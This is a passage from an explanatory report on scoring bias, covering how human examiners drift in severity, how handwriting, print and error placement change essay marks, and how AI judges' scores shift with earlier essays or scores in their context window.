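Some older studies also found that examiners' severity changes over time. In *Single Score Versus Multiple Score Reading* (Coffman and Kurfman, 1966), four readers marked answers to an essay question from an American history examination. Meadows and Billington report that, in a 1968 publication by Coffman and Kurfman, raters of history papers were more severe on the second day than on the first. The Canvas records show a change in the same direction.

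In the week-long study discussed under drift, Congdon and McQueen had examiners re-mark scripts from the first day at the end of the week. Examiners' severity changed from day to day, so applying a single correction to each examiner's marks for the whole week would have got some of them wrong. But these changes would consistently favour essays marked early only if examiners all became harsher over time.

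In 1960, Farrell and Gilbert studied the spread of marks instead of their level, using undergraduate scripts that examiners had marked in alphabetical order. They predicted that examiners would give more extreme results as they went on, because they would grow more confident or tired. Meadows and Billington report a small but highly significant effect of this kind, with first-class and very poor results more common among surnames after K. Being marked late would then help strong candidates and hurt weak ones.

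In English public examinations, examiners have two to three weeks to mark their scripts, and staff have long believed that accuracy drops towards the end. Pinot de Moira and colleagues questioned this belief because supervisors are also short of time by then and concentrate on the examiners who worry them most, so they see an unusual amount of bad marking. Morrissy (2000) analysed re-marked scripts in English, geography and theatre studies and found no evidence that a script's place in an examiner's allocation had an important effect, or that severity drifted. Pinot de Moira and colleagues found only minor changes in A-level English.

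These results don't necessarily contradict the Canvas study. Someone who marks scripts every evening for three weeks reaches the end of a sitting many times, so any harshness late in the evening would be spread across the whole allocation. English examiners also meet to agree on standards before they start, and senior examiners check their work, whereas the graders in the Canvas study were mostly graduate students, according to KQED. An examination board also might not consider a fall of a fifth of a standard deviation or less "important".

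Checking examiners' marking may itself cause their severity to drift. In 1999 Pinot de Moira found that some examiners who looked lenient in an early check looked severe in a later one, and vice versa, perhaps because they overcorrected after feedback.

Measurement Inc.'s *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program* reports that essay scoring in American school tests became slightly more severe on some traits and moderately more lenient on others. Together, these shifts changed a student's final result by less than one point on the tests' reporting scales.

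Other raters have become more generous over time. The Association for Psychological Science's *Ratings Rise Over Time Because They Feel Easier to Make* describes research by Kieran O'Connor and Amar Cheema, who found that average scores from the three core judges of the television show *Dancing With the Stars* rose over 20 seasons, in a sample of 5,511 scores. Grades also rose, from about a B+ to an A−, when a university instructor taught the same course about 20 times. Neither improvement by the dancers or students nor general grade inflation accounted for these increases.

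O'Connor and Cheema also ran an experiment in which 168 students rated ten short stories, one a day, over two weeks. Each student read the stories in a random order, so later stories were no better on average, but ratings still tended to rise with each one. The students said that rating had become easier, quicker and more enjoyable, but they didn't think they had become more generous. O'Connor and Cheema argue that people mistake the ease of rating a story for a quality of the story.

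### Tired, practised or settled?

Pei and colleagues suspect fatigue. If they are right, scores should fall during a sitting and recover after a rest, which could be tested with the time stamps in the Canvas records. Fatigue should also make marking less accurate, but it's less obvious why it should make marking harsher. A tired grader can overlook mistakes as well as good points, which would make some scores too high and others too low. The ruder comments suggest that irritability may be making graders harsher.

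Practice might only make raters more accurate, which wouldn't push their scores consistently up or down. O'Connor and Cheema suggest that it makes them more generous, an effect that should last overnight. Their students read one story a day, so they could gain practice without getting very tired. A Canvas grader with 50 submissions to get through has little time to gain practice and is more likely to get tired. The same person could therefore become stricter over an evening and more lenient over a year, although none of these studies followed the same raters over both periods.

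A third possibility is that a rater's standard takes time to settle. The first few essays are hard to judge because the rater doesn't yet know what the class can do. This may have contributed to the early fall in scores in the Canvas records, but it can't explain the later one. If it were the main cause, scores would change over the first few essays and then level off. Instead they kept falling, and the drop between places 41–50 and 51–60 was larger than the drop between the first ten places and the second ten.

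KQED mentions another explanation from the 2024 draft, that graders who have given a string of As feel they ought to be stricter. If so, scores should fall most after a strong start and hardly at all when the pile opens with weak work. Earlier scores would then be influencing later ones, as in the previous section, but the effect would build up over the whole pile.

Of these explanations, fatigue requires a body, while practice, a settling standard and holding back after giving too many As all require some memory of earlier essays. A model that scores each essay in a fresh call has neither, and scoring essays doesn't retrain it, so the human research gives no reason to expect an order effect. A developer can check this by submitting the same essay several times at the start of a run and several times at the end. If the scores differ reliably, the likely causes are a change of model or earlier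 text left in the prompt. If earlier essays stay in the context window, the explanations that depend on memory, though not fatigue, become possible again.

### Early and late within one essay

Marking each essay in a fresh call stops an AI judge from being influenced by the other essays, but the order of material within the essay could still affect the mark. Gardiner (2004), in *Composition Evaluation as an Unfolding Process*, tested whether mistakes lower the mark more when they appear early in the essay.

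Gardiner took 20 student essays that had scored near the pass mark on a writing test that undergraduates in Georgia's public universities had to pass. Each essay became two versions with the same kinds and numbers of errors. One version had 16 errors in the first half and three in the second, and the other had the reverse. Copyists wrote them out by hand on official paper, and the organisers slipped them into the stacks at a real scoring session in 1998. The raters didn't know about the experiment, and none of them saw both versions of the same essay. Three raters scored each version from 1 to 4, where 2 was a pass.

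Essays with their errors at the start averaged 1.87, and those with their errors at the end averaged 2.15. The effect size (d), calculated from the counts of each score, is about 0.4. Most of the difference was at the upper end of the scale. Five of the 60 ratings for essays with early errors were a 3 or 4, compared with 17 of the 60 for essays with late errors. Four of the 20 essays failed in each condition, so moving the errors did not change how many students would have passed.

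In a second study, raters scored essays on a computer as they read, and their ratings were again generally higher when the clumsy writing came late. A third study used portfolios, each containing several essays by one student, and first impressions mattered much less. Raters averaged the quality of the essays fairly accurately, though Gardiner's portfolios were more uniform than real ones usually are.

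The results for single essays have at least two possible explanations. A bad opening may affect how a rater judges everything after it, or a hurried rater may decide early and skim the rest, missing errors in the second half. Gardiner's scores fit both explanations. The second depends on the rater being short of time and patience, so it gives little reason to expect the same fault in an AI judge. The first could apply to any judge that gives too much weight to the opening, and a developer could test for it by moving the errors as Gardiner did.

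## How much do handwriting, typing and layout change a score?

In 1927, James asked teachers to score four average compositions by high school seniors, two in good handwriting and two in poor. Two months later, when the teachers had probably forgotten their first scores, they scored the same compositions with the good and poor handwriting swapped. *It Is More Than Just the Message* (Graham, Harris and Hebert, 2011) reports that the neater copies scored 9 points higher.

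Reversing the handwriting made this a fair test. If the teachers had become stricter over the two months, all four compositions would have lost points, whichever way their handwriting had changed, and the losses would have cancelled out in the comparison.

In most later experiments, messy handwriting lowered an essay's score. Typing out a handwritten essay usually lowers its score too, even though it makes the essay easier to read. Both findings come mainly from experiments more than 20 years old, and the one about messy handwriting may not apply to trained examiners.

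### Averaging the experiments

In a meta-analysis, Graham and colleagues averaged the results of experiments from 17 papers, which they found by searching nearly 7,000 records. In most of these, researchers made two versions of a piece of student writing with the same content. The versions differed in handwriting quality, in the number of spelling or grammar errors, or in whether they were handwritten or printed. Teachers, trainee teachers, graduate students or college instructors then scored them. Graham and colleagues calculated an effect size (d) for each comparison and gave the more precise ones more weight in the average.

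The last column of the table applies their averages to the phone essay. It assumes that the better version gets 11 out of 20 and that scores have a standard deviation of 3.

| Change to the essay | Comparisons | Average d | Phone essay's new score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor handwriting instead of good, all writers | 9 | −0.76 | 8.7 |
| Poor handwriting, school pupils only | 5 | −1.03 | 7.9 |
| Poor handwriting, college students only | 4 | −0.39 | 9.8 |
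| Grammar errors | 5 | −0.56 | 9.3 |
| Print instead of handwriting | 7 | −0.48 | 9.6 |
| Spelling errors | 5 | −0.38 | 9.9 |

An effect of −0.76 would move the phone essay out of the middle band (9 to 12). If the scores follow a bell curve, the messy copy's average score would be higher than only about 22% of the neat copy's scores.

In many of the handwriting experiments, dozens of raters scored the same essay, so the standard deviation probably measures how much raters disagreed about that essay. The −0.76 therefore doesn't mean that the student would fall to the 22nd percentile of the class. In the print experiments, a few raters scored many essays, so the standard deviation mostly measures how much the essays differed. Because the −0.76 for handwriting and the −0.48 for print are on different scales, we can't conclude that messy handwriting lowers a score more than print does.

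The nine handwriting results also vary a lot, from −1.30 to slightly above zero. Graham and colleagues estimate that 81% of this variation reflects real differences between the experiments. The writer's age accounts for some of it, but nearly three-quarters of the raters behind the large figure for school pupils took part in two experiments that Sheppard published in 1929.

Raters were trained to use a scoring scheme in six of the seven print experiments but in none of the nine handwriting experiments. This difference matters for examinations, where examiners get training.

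In four of the five spelling experiments, raters were supposed to score the content, not the English, so the spelling penalty was a presentation effect. It's unclear how many errors it takes to cause a penalty. Misspelling 3% of the words, which would be about two words in the phone essay, had an effect of −0.59 in one experiment, but misspelling 13% had no effect in another.

### Ease of reading mistaken for quality

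Sheppard described three ways a rater might react to a paper with such flaws. The rater might give up partway through and give a low grade, glance at the paper and give whatever grade the student seems to deserve, or read it all but think less of the answer. An examination board can forbid the first two reactions, but a rater may not notice the third.

Greifeneder and colleagues studied this third reaction in three experiments published in 2010. Sweiry (2025), in *Making sense of mode effects*, a review for England's examinations regulator Ofqual, reports that raters gave higher grades to essays in more legible handwriting and thought more highly of the writers' abilities, whether the content was good, medium or poor. Greifeneder and colleagues explain this by fluency, or how easily a reader takes in a text. They argue that easy reading is pleasant, and the reader mistakes that feeling for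 a sign of quality. O'Connor and Cheema gave a similar explanation for why people's ratings of short stories rose with practice.

Fluency can't be the only cause, though. In 1979, Bull and Stevens gave 72 raters, mostly school teachers, the same essay with a photograph of its supposed author. Some raters read the essay in good handwriting, some in poor handwriting and some in type. The presentation affected scores only when the photograph showed a woman. The photograph didn't change how easy the handwriting was to read, so these raters must have been reacting partly to what they expected of the writer. Bull and Stevens suggested that people expect women to have better handwriting and so think worse of a woman whose handwriting is poor.

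The rater's own handwriting may matter too. Huck and Bounds found in 1972 that legibility influenced raters with neat handwriting but not those with messy handwriting. Raters with messy handwriting may find other people's messy handwriting easier to read, which would fit the fluency explanation, or they may just be more forgiving of it.

### Why does print lower a score?

Essays that are easier to read do not always score higher. In 1994, when the Educational Testing Service, an American testing organisation, was preparing to offer a test for new teachers on computer, Powers and colleagues had raters score the same essays in handwriting and in print. The researchers had broadly expected the printed versions to score higher, but the handwritten ones did.

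In *Effects of Handwriting and Computer-Print on Composition Scores*, Russell and Tao (2004) repeated the experiment with 172 essays from a Massachusetts school test. They typed out the handwritten essays with all their errors and presented each one in handwriting, single-spaced print and double-spaced print. Each grade level had six raters, none of whom saw the same essay twice. Two raters scored each version, and their scores added up to a maximum of 20 points.

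| Pupils | Handwriting | Single-spaced print | Double-spaced print |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade 4 | 14.8 | 12.8 | 13.1 |
| Grade 8 | 16.1 | 13.9 | 14.0 |
| Grade 10 | 15.3 | 13.9 | 13.0 |

The handwritten versions scored higher in every grade, by between 1.4 and 2.3 points. Russell and Tao looked at several possible reasons.

One explanation is that errors are easier to see in print. Two readers went once through 30 of the grade 8 essays, half in handwriting and half in print, and marked every error they noticed. They marked an average of 4.69 spelling errors per essay in handwriting and 8.23 in print. Since these were the same essays, the readers missed about four in ten of the misspellings in handwriting that they would have noticed in print. They also marked about four times as many confusing passages in print, so print may also make muddled thinking easier to see. Two readers are very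 few, but 14 of the 18 raters also said they had noticed many more mechanical errors in print.

Typed essays may also score lower because they take up less space and so look like less work. If so, double spacing should have raised their scores, but it made little difference in grades 4 and 8, and in grade 10 the double-spaced essays scored slightly lower. Powers and colleagues had reduced the print penalty with double spacing, but they had also warned their raters about the penalty, and the warning may have caused the reduction.

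Raters may also expect more of printed work. Nearly all the teachers said their own students write rough drafts by hand and final drafts on a computer, so they were used to treating print as finished work. Five raters had to keep reminding themselves that the printed essays were not final drafts. Four felt closer to the writer when they could see the handwriting, and one of them said crossings-out showed a student who had "really tried hard". A rater who thinks this way may excuse a handwritten error that would look careless in print.

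The evidence for these last two explanations is weaker, because none of the raters thought they had used different standards until Russell and Tao told them about the print penalty. They may have been thinking up reasons for it rather than remembering what they had done.

Raters also seem to read handwritten and printed essays differently. In 1993, Wolfe and colleagues asked raters to think aloud as they marked. According to *Does typing or handwriting exam responses make any difference* (Lestari, 2024), a review of 47 studies, the raters read less of a handwritten essay at a time and stopped more often to comment, particularly on organisation and the writer's voice. With printed essays, they saved most of their comments for the end and talked more about how the writer had developed the essay.

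### Can training remove the print penalty?

In a second study from the same year, *The Influence of Computer-Print on Rater Scores*, Russell and Tao tried to remove the penalty in three ways. They took 60 other grade 8 essays and added two versions of each, one in print with the spelling corrected and one in a script font that looks like handwriting. All 12 raters had three hours of ordinary training in the scoring scheme. Four then had extra training about the print penalty and scored only the handwritten and plain printed versions.

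| Raters | Handwriting | Print | Print with spelling corrected | Script font |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight with ordinary training | 15.30 | 14.02 | 14.83 | 15.75 |
| Four with extra training | 15.07 | 15.22 | – | – |

Raters with only ordinary training scored print 1.3 points lower than handwriting. Correcting the spelling recovered 0.8 of those points, although this gain was not statistically significant. Russell and Tao concluded that visible spelling errors explain at most a fraction of the penalty.

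But this comparison can't show how much of the penalty arises because errors are easier to see in print. The scoring scheme gave marks for correct English, so correcting the spelling should raise the score in any format. Russell and Tao would also have needed a handwritten version with the spelling corrected. If visibility adds to the penalty, correcting the spelling should raise the score more in print than in handwriting.

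The script font removed the penalty completely. Four of the eight raters complained that it was very hard to read or tired their eyes. One admitted to scanning the essays for predictable features, and two others said they tended to score on a general impression. The hardest version to read had the highest average, which is the opposite of what the fluency explanation predicts but fits the idea that raters miss errors when a text is hard to read. The larger letters also made the essays look longer, which may have raised their scores.

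The extra training worked better. Raters learned about the earlier research, compared essays in both formats, scored four essays in each format and discussed the differences. Russell and Tao also suggested that raters keep a mental count of errors and think about what was influencing them before settling on a score. These raters scored printed essays only 0.15 points higher, a difference that was not statistically significant.

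Most of the change was in the scores for printed essays, which the trained raters marked 1.2 points higher than the other raters did. Their scores for handwritten essays were about the same. The trained raters may have judged the printed essays more fairly, or they may have closed the gap by adding a point to every printed essay, since they knew which bias they were supposed to avoid. If the training had made them more accurate, you would expect the two raters who scored each essay to agree more. They were within one point of each other more often than the other raters, but they gave exactly the same total less often. The result is promising but needs repeating, because there were only four raters.

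The extra training was also quite specific. The eight other raters had three hours of ordinary training and still gave printed essays lower marks. Graham and colleagues note that such training didn't remove the effect in any of the experiments they reviewed. A board that wants to prevent this effect should show its examiners the same essay in both formats rather than rely on a good rubric.

### Paragraphs, colour and underlining

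There is much less research on layout than on handwriting. Klein and Taub (2005), in *The effect of variations in handwriting and print on evaluation of student essays*, gave 53 teachers compositions that impartial experts had graded at 80%. The compositions differed in legibility, writing tool and decoration, such as colour and underlining. Teachers let a feature affect the grade if they considered it relevant and fair to count, and these effects added up. They overlooked features they considered irrelevant.

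Legibility clearly affected scores in this experiment. In the figures that Graham and colleagues used, poor handwriting had an effect of −1.10, one of the largest in the meta-analysis. Differences between the compositions may have contributed, because each appeared in only one handwriting, but three judges had found them similar in quality.

The experiment suggests that some presentation effects are deliberate. A teacher who believes neat work deserves credit hasn't mistaken easy reading for quality, so learning about fluency won't change that teacher's grades. A rubric that gives no marks for neatness might change them, because it settles what is fair to count.

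Paragraphs and length can also shape a rater's first impression. No More Marking's *Can AI solve handwriting bias* quotes experienced examiners from a 2018 Ofqual study of GCSE English, an exam that pupils in England take at about 16. One examiner said that a script with two and a half sides of writing, in paragraphs and readable handwriting, often looked like 5 out of 8 even before they had read a word. This might be a good guess on average, since pupils who write in paragraphs probably write better in other ways too. But a pupil with good ideas and no paragraphs would lose marks unless the examiner then read the script with an open mind.

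### Do trained examiners ignore messy handwriting?

Several studies of trained examiners found no effect of handwriting, but most of them were weak tests.

Massey (1983) found that untidiness was unrelated to the marks examiners gave A-level English literature scripts. Longer scripts and those with more quotations scored higher. But Massey compared different candidates' scripts, not neat and messy copies of the same script. If strong candidates write fast and untidily because they have a lot to say, their better answers could hide a penalty for untidiness. Massey also warned that examiners in other subjects or at other boards might be more influenced by untidiness.

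In *What's in a name*, Baird (1998) kept the content of scripts the same but varied the handwriting between "male" and "female" styles, to test whether examiners favour one sex. Eight chemistry examiners and 16 English literature examiners marked 30 scripts in each subject, and Baird found no bias. The result is only weak evidence about the effect of messy handwriting.

Craig (2001), in *Rater's perception of handwriting legibility and word-processing in l2 writing assessment*, tested this more directly with essays by people writing in English as a second language. Four expert raters scored 20 original essays and 20 copies in neat handwriting, messy handwriting or print. Legibility made no difference, but the printed essays scored lower than the handwritten ones. With only 20 copies and four raters, Craig could easily have missed a moderate effect of legibility. But the Scottish Examination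 Board got a similar result in 1992, when it sent examiners English scripts that differed in handwriting and in several details about the candidate. The only significant effect was a lower average mark for typewritten scripts.

Brown (2003) found that messy handwriting can raise a score. In essays from IELTS, an English test for people who want to study or work abroad, handwritten versions scored higher than typed ones, and the difference was greatest for the least legible scripts. Brown suggested that poor handwriting hid errors and that the effort of deciphering it distracted examiners from the grammar. Differences between the essays may explain why this seems to contradict the meta-analysis. People writing in a second language make many errors that bad handwriting can hide. The older experiments often used an average essay and scored it for content, so hiding errors would have helped less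 and the annoyance of reading a messy page may have mattered more. An experiment could check this by adding errors to an essay and copying both the original and the altered version in neat and messy handwriting.

Experience alone probably doesn't stop handwriting from affecting a rater's scores. In 1976, Markham had 45 teachers and 36 student teachers rate paragraphs that varied in content and handwriting. Papers in better handwriting consistently scored higher whatever their content, and the teachers' experience and qualifications had no significant influence on their scores. Briggs (1980) had practising English teachers mark copies of real examination scripts in five handwriting styles, and concluded that handwriting might decide whether some 16-year-olds passed.

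The examiners had a detailed mark scheme and training in how to use it, and these teachers mostly lacked both. The scheme and training may well protect candidates with messy handwriting, but no large experiment has compared trained and untrained raters on the same neat and messy copies. There is stronger evidence that ordinary training doesn't remove the print penalty.

### Is the print penalty disappearing?

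If raters give typed essays lower marks because they think of print as a final draft, the penalty should shrink as students type more of their everyday work. Some recent results fit this. *Presentation-mode effects in large-scale writing assessments* (Canz and colleagues, 2020) found that raters scored typed transcripts higher than the handwritten originals. Sweiry reports that the study used 430 essays from lower-secondary pupils and 19 trained raters. The advantage of typing was smaller for essays with several grammatical errors, as you would expect if errors are easier to see in print.

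The advantage was also larger for weaker texts. Similarly, Sweedler-Brown (1991) found a print penalty for essays that had scored high in handwriting but not for those that had scored low. But that result may be a statistical artefact. Some essays score high partly because their raters were generous, and those essays would tend to score lower the second time in any format. Essays that scored low because of strict raters would tend to score higher, which could cancel out a print penalty.

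Pearson's *Digital Assessment Research* (2024) reports small differences between handwritten and typed answers on the question worth the most marks in the company's International GCSE English Language examination, with handwritten answers sometimes scoring slightly higher. Some examiners said typed answers seemed shorter, which was one of the explanations Powers and colleagues had considered 30 years earlier.

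An average difference near zero can hide large differences between raters. In *A Comparative Analysis of Human and AI-Based Assessments of Second Language Essays*, Karimi had 10 human raters and GPT-4 score 75 essays from an English proficiency examination in both handwritten and typed form. Overall, the scores for the two formats didn't differ significantly. But seven of the 10 human raters had a statistically significant bias related to format, and 27 of the 75 essays got significantly different results in the two formats. All the human raters said they preferred typed essays, yet some gave higher scores to the handwritten versions. Opposite biases can cancel out in the average and still affect a student whose essay goes to only one of these raters.

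Other recent studies test whether students write better when they type. *Students Who Use Keyboards Get Better Exam Results, Research Finds* (Adams, 2025), in *The Guardian*, reported on a University College London study in which pupils scored much higher in mock exams when they used a word processor. *Are we testing what we think we are* (Coss, 2025) found that 60 university students learning Chinese wrote more and scored higher when they typed. The students wrote different texts in the two formats, so the higher scores don't show that raters prefer print. If the raters saw the typed answers in print, a print penalty could have hidden part of the improvement.

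Evidence from real examinations is scarce. *On-screen assessment and mode effects* (Dodds, El Masri and Stratton, 2025) reviewed 78 empirical studies of paper and on-screen assessment, only 10 of which used results from live end-of-course or similar assessments. *Handwriting versus typing exam scripts* (Lestari, 2024) points out that many of the studies on marking are about 20 years old. Lestari's examination board, Cambridge, plans to train its examiners to mark digital and paper examinations alongside each other.

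The print penalty will probably matter more as boards gradually introduce typed examinations, because it can change who gets the higher grade once some candidates type and others write by hand. According to the University of Buckingham's *Last week Ofqual published research into the use of computers for learning* (2026), Ofqual concluded that most GCSE and A-level subjects should not have on-screen examinations for now.

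## Does an AI judge's score depend on what it has already scored?

An AI judge's score can depend on earlier work if that work or its score is still in the context window. Researchers have found this in running conversations, in prompts that contain many texts, and in prompts that mention an earlier score. They know less about whether earlier work raises or lowers the score. The experiment most like the human contrast studies mostly found contrast, but it tested older models judging search results rather than essays.

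### What the judge can see

The table lists what the judge has in view besides the instructions and the essay it is scoring.

| Set-up | What else the judge can see | Human effects it could reproduce |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh call for each essay | Nothing | Presentation effects only |
| Running conversation | Earlier essays, with its own scores and comments | Contrast, assimilation, order |
| Several essays in one prompt | All the other essays, and the scores it has written so far | Contrast, assimilation, order |
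| Earlier score passed on as a note | A score, but no other essay | Assimilation |

When several essays share a prompt, the judge is like a rater who reads the whole pile before giving the first score.

### A running conversation

Zhou and colleagues tested whether grading history affects scores, using the first 50 of 180 student reports about software engineering papers. Grok-4.1-Fast graded each report independently, then graded them all in alphabetical order of file name with a record of everything graded so far, and then did the same in reverse order. The researchers ran each condition three times and averaged the grades.

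Grades with history differed from independent grades in both orders (p < 0.001), but the two orders did not differ significantly from each other (p = 0.151). Rankings also changed. The intraclass correlation, where 1 is perfect agreement and anything below 0.5 counts as poor, was 0.374 between alphabetical and independent grading, 0.511 between reverse and independent grading, and 0.532 between the two orders. Single runs of independent grading on all 180 reports had agreed at 0.67 or better, and averages of three runs should agree more closely, so random variation probably doesn't fully explain the differences.

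The grades therefore depended on the history, but this is not evidence of contrast or assimilation. File names are unrelated to quality, so both orders put a mixture of good and poor reports before each report. Zhou and colleagues also don't give the average grades, so we don't know whether the history made the judge stricter or more lenient.

The similar overall level in the two orders doesn't rule out an order effect either. If the judge became steadily stricter, reversing the order would move half of the reports later, where they would lose marks, and the other half earlier, where they would gain them. The overall level would stay the same while the rankings changed, which is roughly what happened.

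The sample was small, with one model, one course and some missing responses. Independent grading's bottom fifth included 42% of the reports that teaching assistants had given low grades, compared with 33% and 25% for the two orders with history. But these percentages probably represent five, four and three reports out of 12.

In a much larger experiment, reported in *AMEL*, Temkit (2026) asked 12 models to judge, yes or no, whether code was ready for use, whether comments were appropriate and whether meals were healthy. The models judged each item alone and after 5 to 50 earlier exchanges, in which the verdicts were 90% "no", 90% "yes" or evenly split. In 15.3% of comparisons, a model's most common answer was different with the history than without it.

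Five earlier verdicts had about as much effect as fifty. Verdicts shifted about twice as much on items the model judged inconsistently when it saw them alone as on items it always judged the same way. Similarly, Hughes and colleagues found that average essays are the most easily influenced by their neighbours. In a check on two models, Temkit replaced the earlier judgments with quiz questions, such as one about the capital of France, and the shift was much smaller. So most of the effect came from the earlier judgments rather than from the extra text in the conversation.

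Temkit's abstract says that verdicts follow the history, which would be assimilation, but the paper's own formula points the other way. After a history of mostly "no", the bias score is

P("no" with history) − P("no" alone) = −0.113

This means "no" became 11 percentage points less common. After a history of mostly "yes", "yes" became 5 points more common, and after an evenly split history "no" became 10 points less common. On this reading, any history made the models more lenient, and a history of mostly "no" had the largest effect. That would be a general shift toward leniency combined with some contrast. The paper's examples fit this reading. GPT-4.1 Nano rejected five borderline comments every time it judged them alone, and accepted them every time after a history of mostly "no". The direction of the effect remains uncertain until someone reanalyses the responses, which Temkit has published.

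Even within one student's exam, grading turn by turn can produce a different grade than grading the complete transcript from scratch. In *Scalable Conversational Assessment* (2026), GPT-5.2 graded chat-based exams turn by turn and based the final grade on its running assessment. When it regraded 40 complete transcripts from scratch, it gave the same grade only about a third of the time. Claude Fable 5, also grading from scratch, matched the original grades about as rarely, so the difference came from the grading method, not the model.

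### Several texts in one prompt

Developers often put many short texts in one prompt so that they pay for the instructions only once. *Judged in Company* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) tested how this affects individual decisions. Five small models graded 2,000 student answers to science questions and rated 2,000 social media comments for harm, both one at a time and in random batches of 25.

When the researchers shuffled the same items into new batches, 11–22% of the decisions changed. As a control, they kept the batches the same and renamed the labels or reworded the instructions, which changed at most 8.4% of decisions. Four larger models were more consistent, but new batches still changed 6–15% of their decisions. In one example, a student correctly wrote that an organism's optimum condition is in its range of tolerance. A model marked this answer correct when grading it alone and in one batch,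 but only partly correct in two other batches, although the prompt stated that each answer was graded independently.

Accuracy barely changed, because batching corrected some wrong decisions and made some right ones wrong. A developer who checks only overall accuracy would miss these changes, but they matter to a student whose answer passes in one batch and fails in another.

Xie and Alanwar also explain why a small influence can change so many decisions. Suppose that a judge's underlying scores follow a bell curve, that half of them are above the pass mark, and that a share D of their variance comes from the batch. The chance that two batches give an item different decisions is then

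F = arccos(1 − D) / π

If the batch accounts for 1% of the variance, 4.5% of decisions change, and if it accounts for 10%, 14.4% change. When the batch's share of the variance is small, the number of changed decisions grows with the square root of that share, so cutting the share to a quarter only halves the number of changed decisions.

The order of the other texts mattered more than which texts they were. Xie and Alanwar also stopped the judge partway through its answer and replaced either the scores it had already written or the neighbouring texts, which researchers can't do with human raters. Replacing only the earlier scores changed 7–23% of decisions on the next item, and replacing only the texts changed 9–26%. The previous text and the previous score therefore both influence an AI judge, but Xie and Alanwar don't report whether a high earlier score raised or lowered the next one.

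Changing the batches affected easy judgments much less. When the models guessed how many stars a reviewer had given, new batches changed under 4% of the decisions about whether a review was favourable.

### Does good work lower the score of what follows?

*AI Can Be Cognitively Biased* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) came closest to repeating Hales and Tokar's experiment. Models scored how well passages answered a search query, from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (a full answer). Each prompt began with four or eight passages that human assessors had given either all 3s or all 0s. The passages that followed were the same in both versions, and the assessors had given each of them a 2. There were ten queries, with 20 trials for each.

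The table shows the average score for the later passages, calculated from the results for each query. Four passages followed a block of four, and eight followed a block of eight.

| Model | After four 3s | After four 0s | After eight 3s | After eight 0s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.37 | 1.86 | 1.30 | 1.86 |
| GPT-4o | 1.08 | 1.67 | 1.29 | 2.06 |
| LLaMa2-13B | 1.68 | 2.07 | 1.97 | 2.10 |
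| LLaMa2-70B | 1.65 | 2.04 | 1.75 | 1.70 |

Most of these results show contrast. GPT-4o scored the same passages 0.59 points lower after four excellent passages than after four irrelevant ones, a big difference on a scale from 0 to 3. The exception is LLaMa2-70B, which showed contrast with the shorter block and a slight reversal with the longer one.

Chen and colleagues note that a 2013 study by Scholer and colleagues found contrast in human assessors on a similar task. The same kind of change therefore shifted people's scores and most of the models' scores in the same direction. This is a closer match than in most comparisons between human raters and AI judges. But matching a passage to a query is simpler than marking an essay, and the models are long out of date. The experiment also lacks the baseline that Daly and Dickson-Markman wanted, which here would be scores for the same passages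 judged alone.

Newer judges may not all react the same way. According to *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026), seeing peer context led some judges to rate the same answer higher and others to rate it lower.

### An earlier score without the earlier text

Kapetanovic and colleagues gave their judges an earlier score without any earlier essay. The judges scored 20 texts under the three conditions described at the start. The full note included the earlier score, which was always below the pass mark of 4.

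With the full note, average scores fell reliably for seven of the eight judges. They fell by 0.71 points for Claude-4.5-Sonnet and 0.41 for GPT-4.1, but only 0.03 for Llama-3.3-70B. The share of Claude's judgments that reached the pass mark fell by 22 percentage points.

This looks like assimilation, because the earlier scores were low and the new ones fell. But the full note also added an attempt number, and a judge might mark down a text that seems to have failed before, whatever its exact score. If assimilation is the cause, showing the judge earlier passing scores should raise its new score, but the experiment didn't include any.

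If the judge's score is pulled towards the earlier score (assimilation), an earlier score of 1.0 should lower it more than a 3.9 does. On one piece of creative writing, GPT-4.1's average fell from 5.00 without a note to 4.36 with the full note, but the size of the earlier score made almost no difference, which suggests that the mere presence of the note matters. On a summary, however, each extra point in the earlier score raised the new one by about 0.27, as assimilation predicts.

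A separate classification test gives clearer evidence of assimilation. GPT-4.1 sorted 219 business messages into three classes, with and without a note that gave a randomly chosen wrong class. The note lowered accuracy from 76.3% to 68.5% and raised agreement with the wrong class it named from 11.4% to 18.7%. Nearly all the new errors therefore went to the named class, whereas they should have been spread over both wrong classes if the note had only confused the judge.

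### An experiment that could settle the direction

None of these experiments had an AI judge score the same average essays after good essays and after poor ones. Such a test would be easy to run. A researcher could take 50 average essays, including the phone essay, and have the judge score each of them in five conditions:

- alone
- after five average essays
- after five excellent essays
- after five poor essays
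- after unrelated text of the same length

Each condition except the first would be a running conversation that keeps the judge's own scores for the earlier essays. The average essays provide a baseline and also show whether having any history shifts the scores, as even an evenly split history shifted the verdicts in Temkit's data. If scores dropped after every kind of essay, the cause would be the presence of a history rather than the quality of the earlier essays. Repeating the calls would show how much scores vary by chance, but only testing many different essays would show that the effect is general.

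A second stage could change only the scores recorded for the five excellent essays. The comparison suggested earlier, between 18 and 6, may not work well, because Xie and Alanwar found that models became less certain when the earlier verdicts didn't match the texts. Recording a 6 for an excellent essay might therefore test the model's response to confusion instead of assimilation. Scores of 18 and 15 would both be believable, and if assimilation occurs, the phone essay should still score higher after the 18s than after the 15s.

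### What does a fresh call fix?

Zhou and colleagues, Temkit, and Xie and Alanwar all recommend judging items separately, at least when the decision matters, because the judge can't see the other essays or their scores in a fresh call. One of Zhou and colleagues' recommendations is a fresh session for each *batch* of reports, but that would be too weak because reports in the same batch could still influence each other. A fresh call also doesn't help if the developer's software copies an earlier score into the prompt, so the developer has to remove that score too.

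The usual objection is cost, but providers now charge much less for instructions that they have stored from an earlier call. Suppose the instructions and rubric take up 5,000 tokens, an essay takes up 500, and stored tokens cost a tenth of the normal price. By Xie and Alanwar's formula, a separate call costs as much as

0.1 × 5,000 + 500 = 1,000 tokens

of input, compared with 5,500 without storage. A batch of 25 without storage costs 5,000 / 25 + 500 = 700 tokens per essay. This leaves out the judge's reply and the one-time cost of storing the instructions, and the shared text has to come before the essay. Separate calls are still dearer in this example, but not by much.

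Alternatives that keep the batches work less well. Xie and Alanwar had the models grade each batch in nine different orders and took the majority decision, but 52–60% of the disagreements between batches remained. Smaller batches helped only a little. Even with five items per prompt, 9–16% of decisions differed from those the model made when it graded each item alone.

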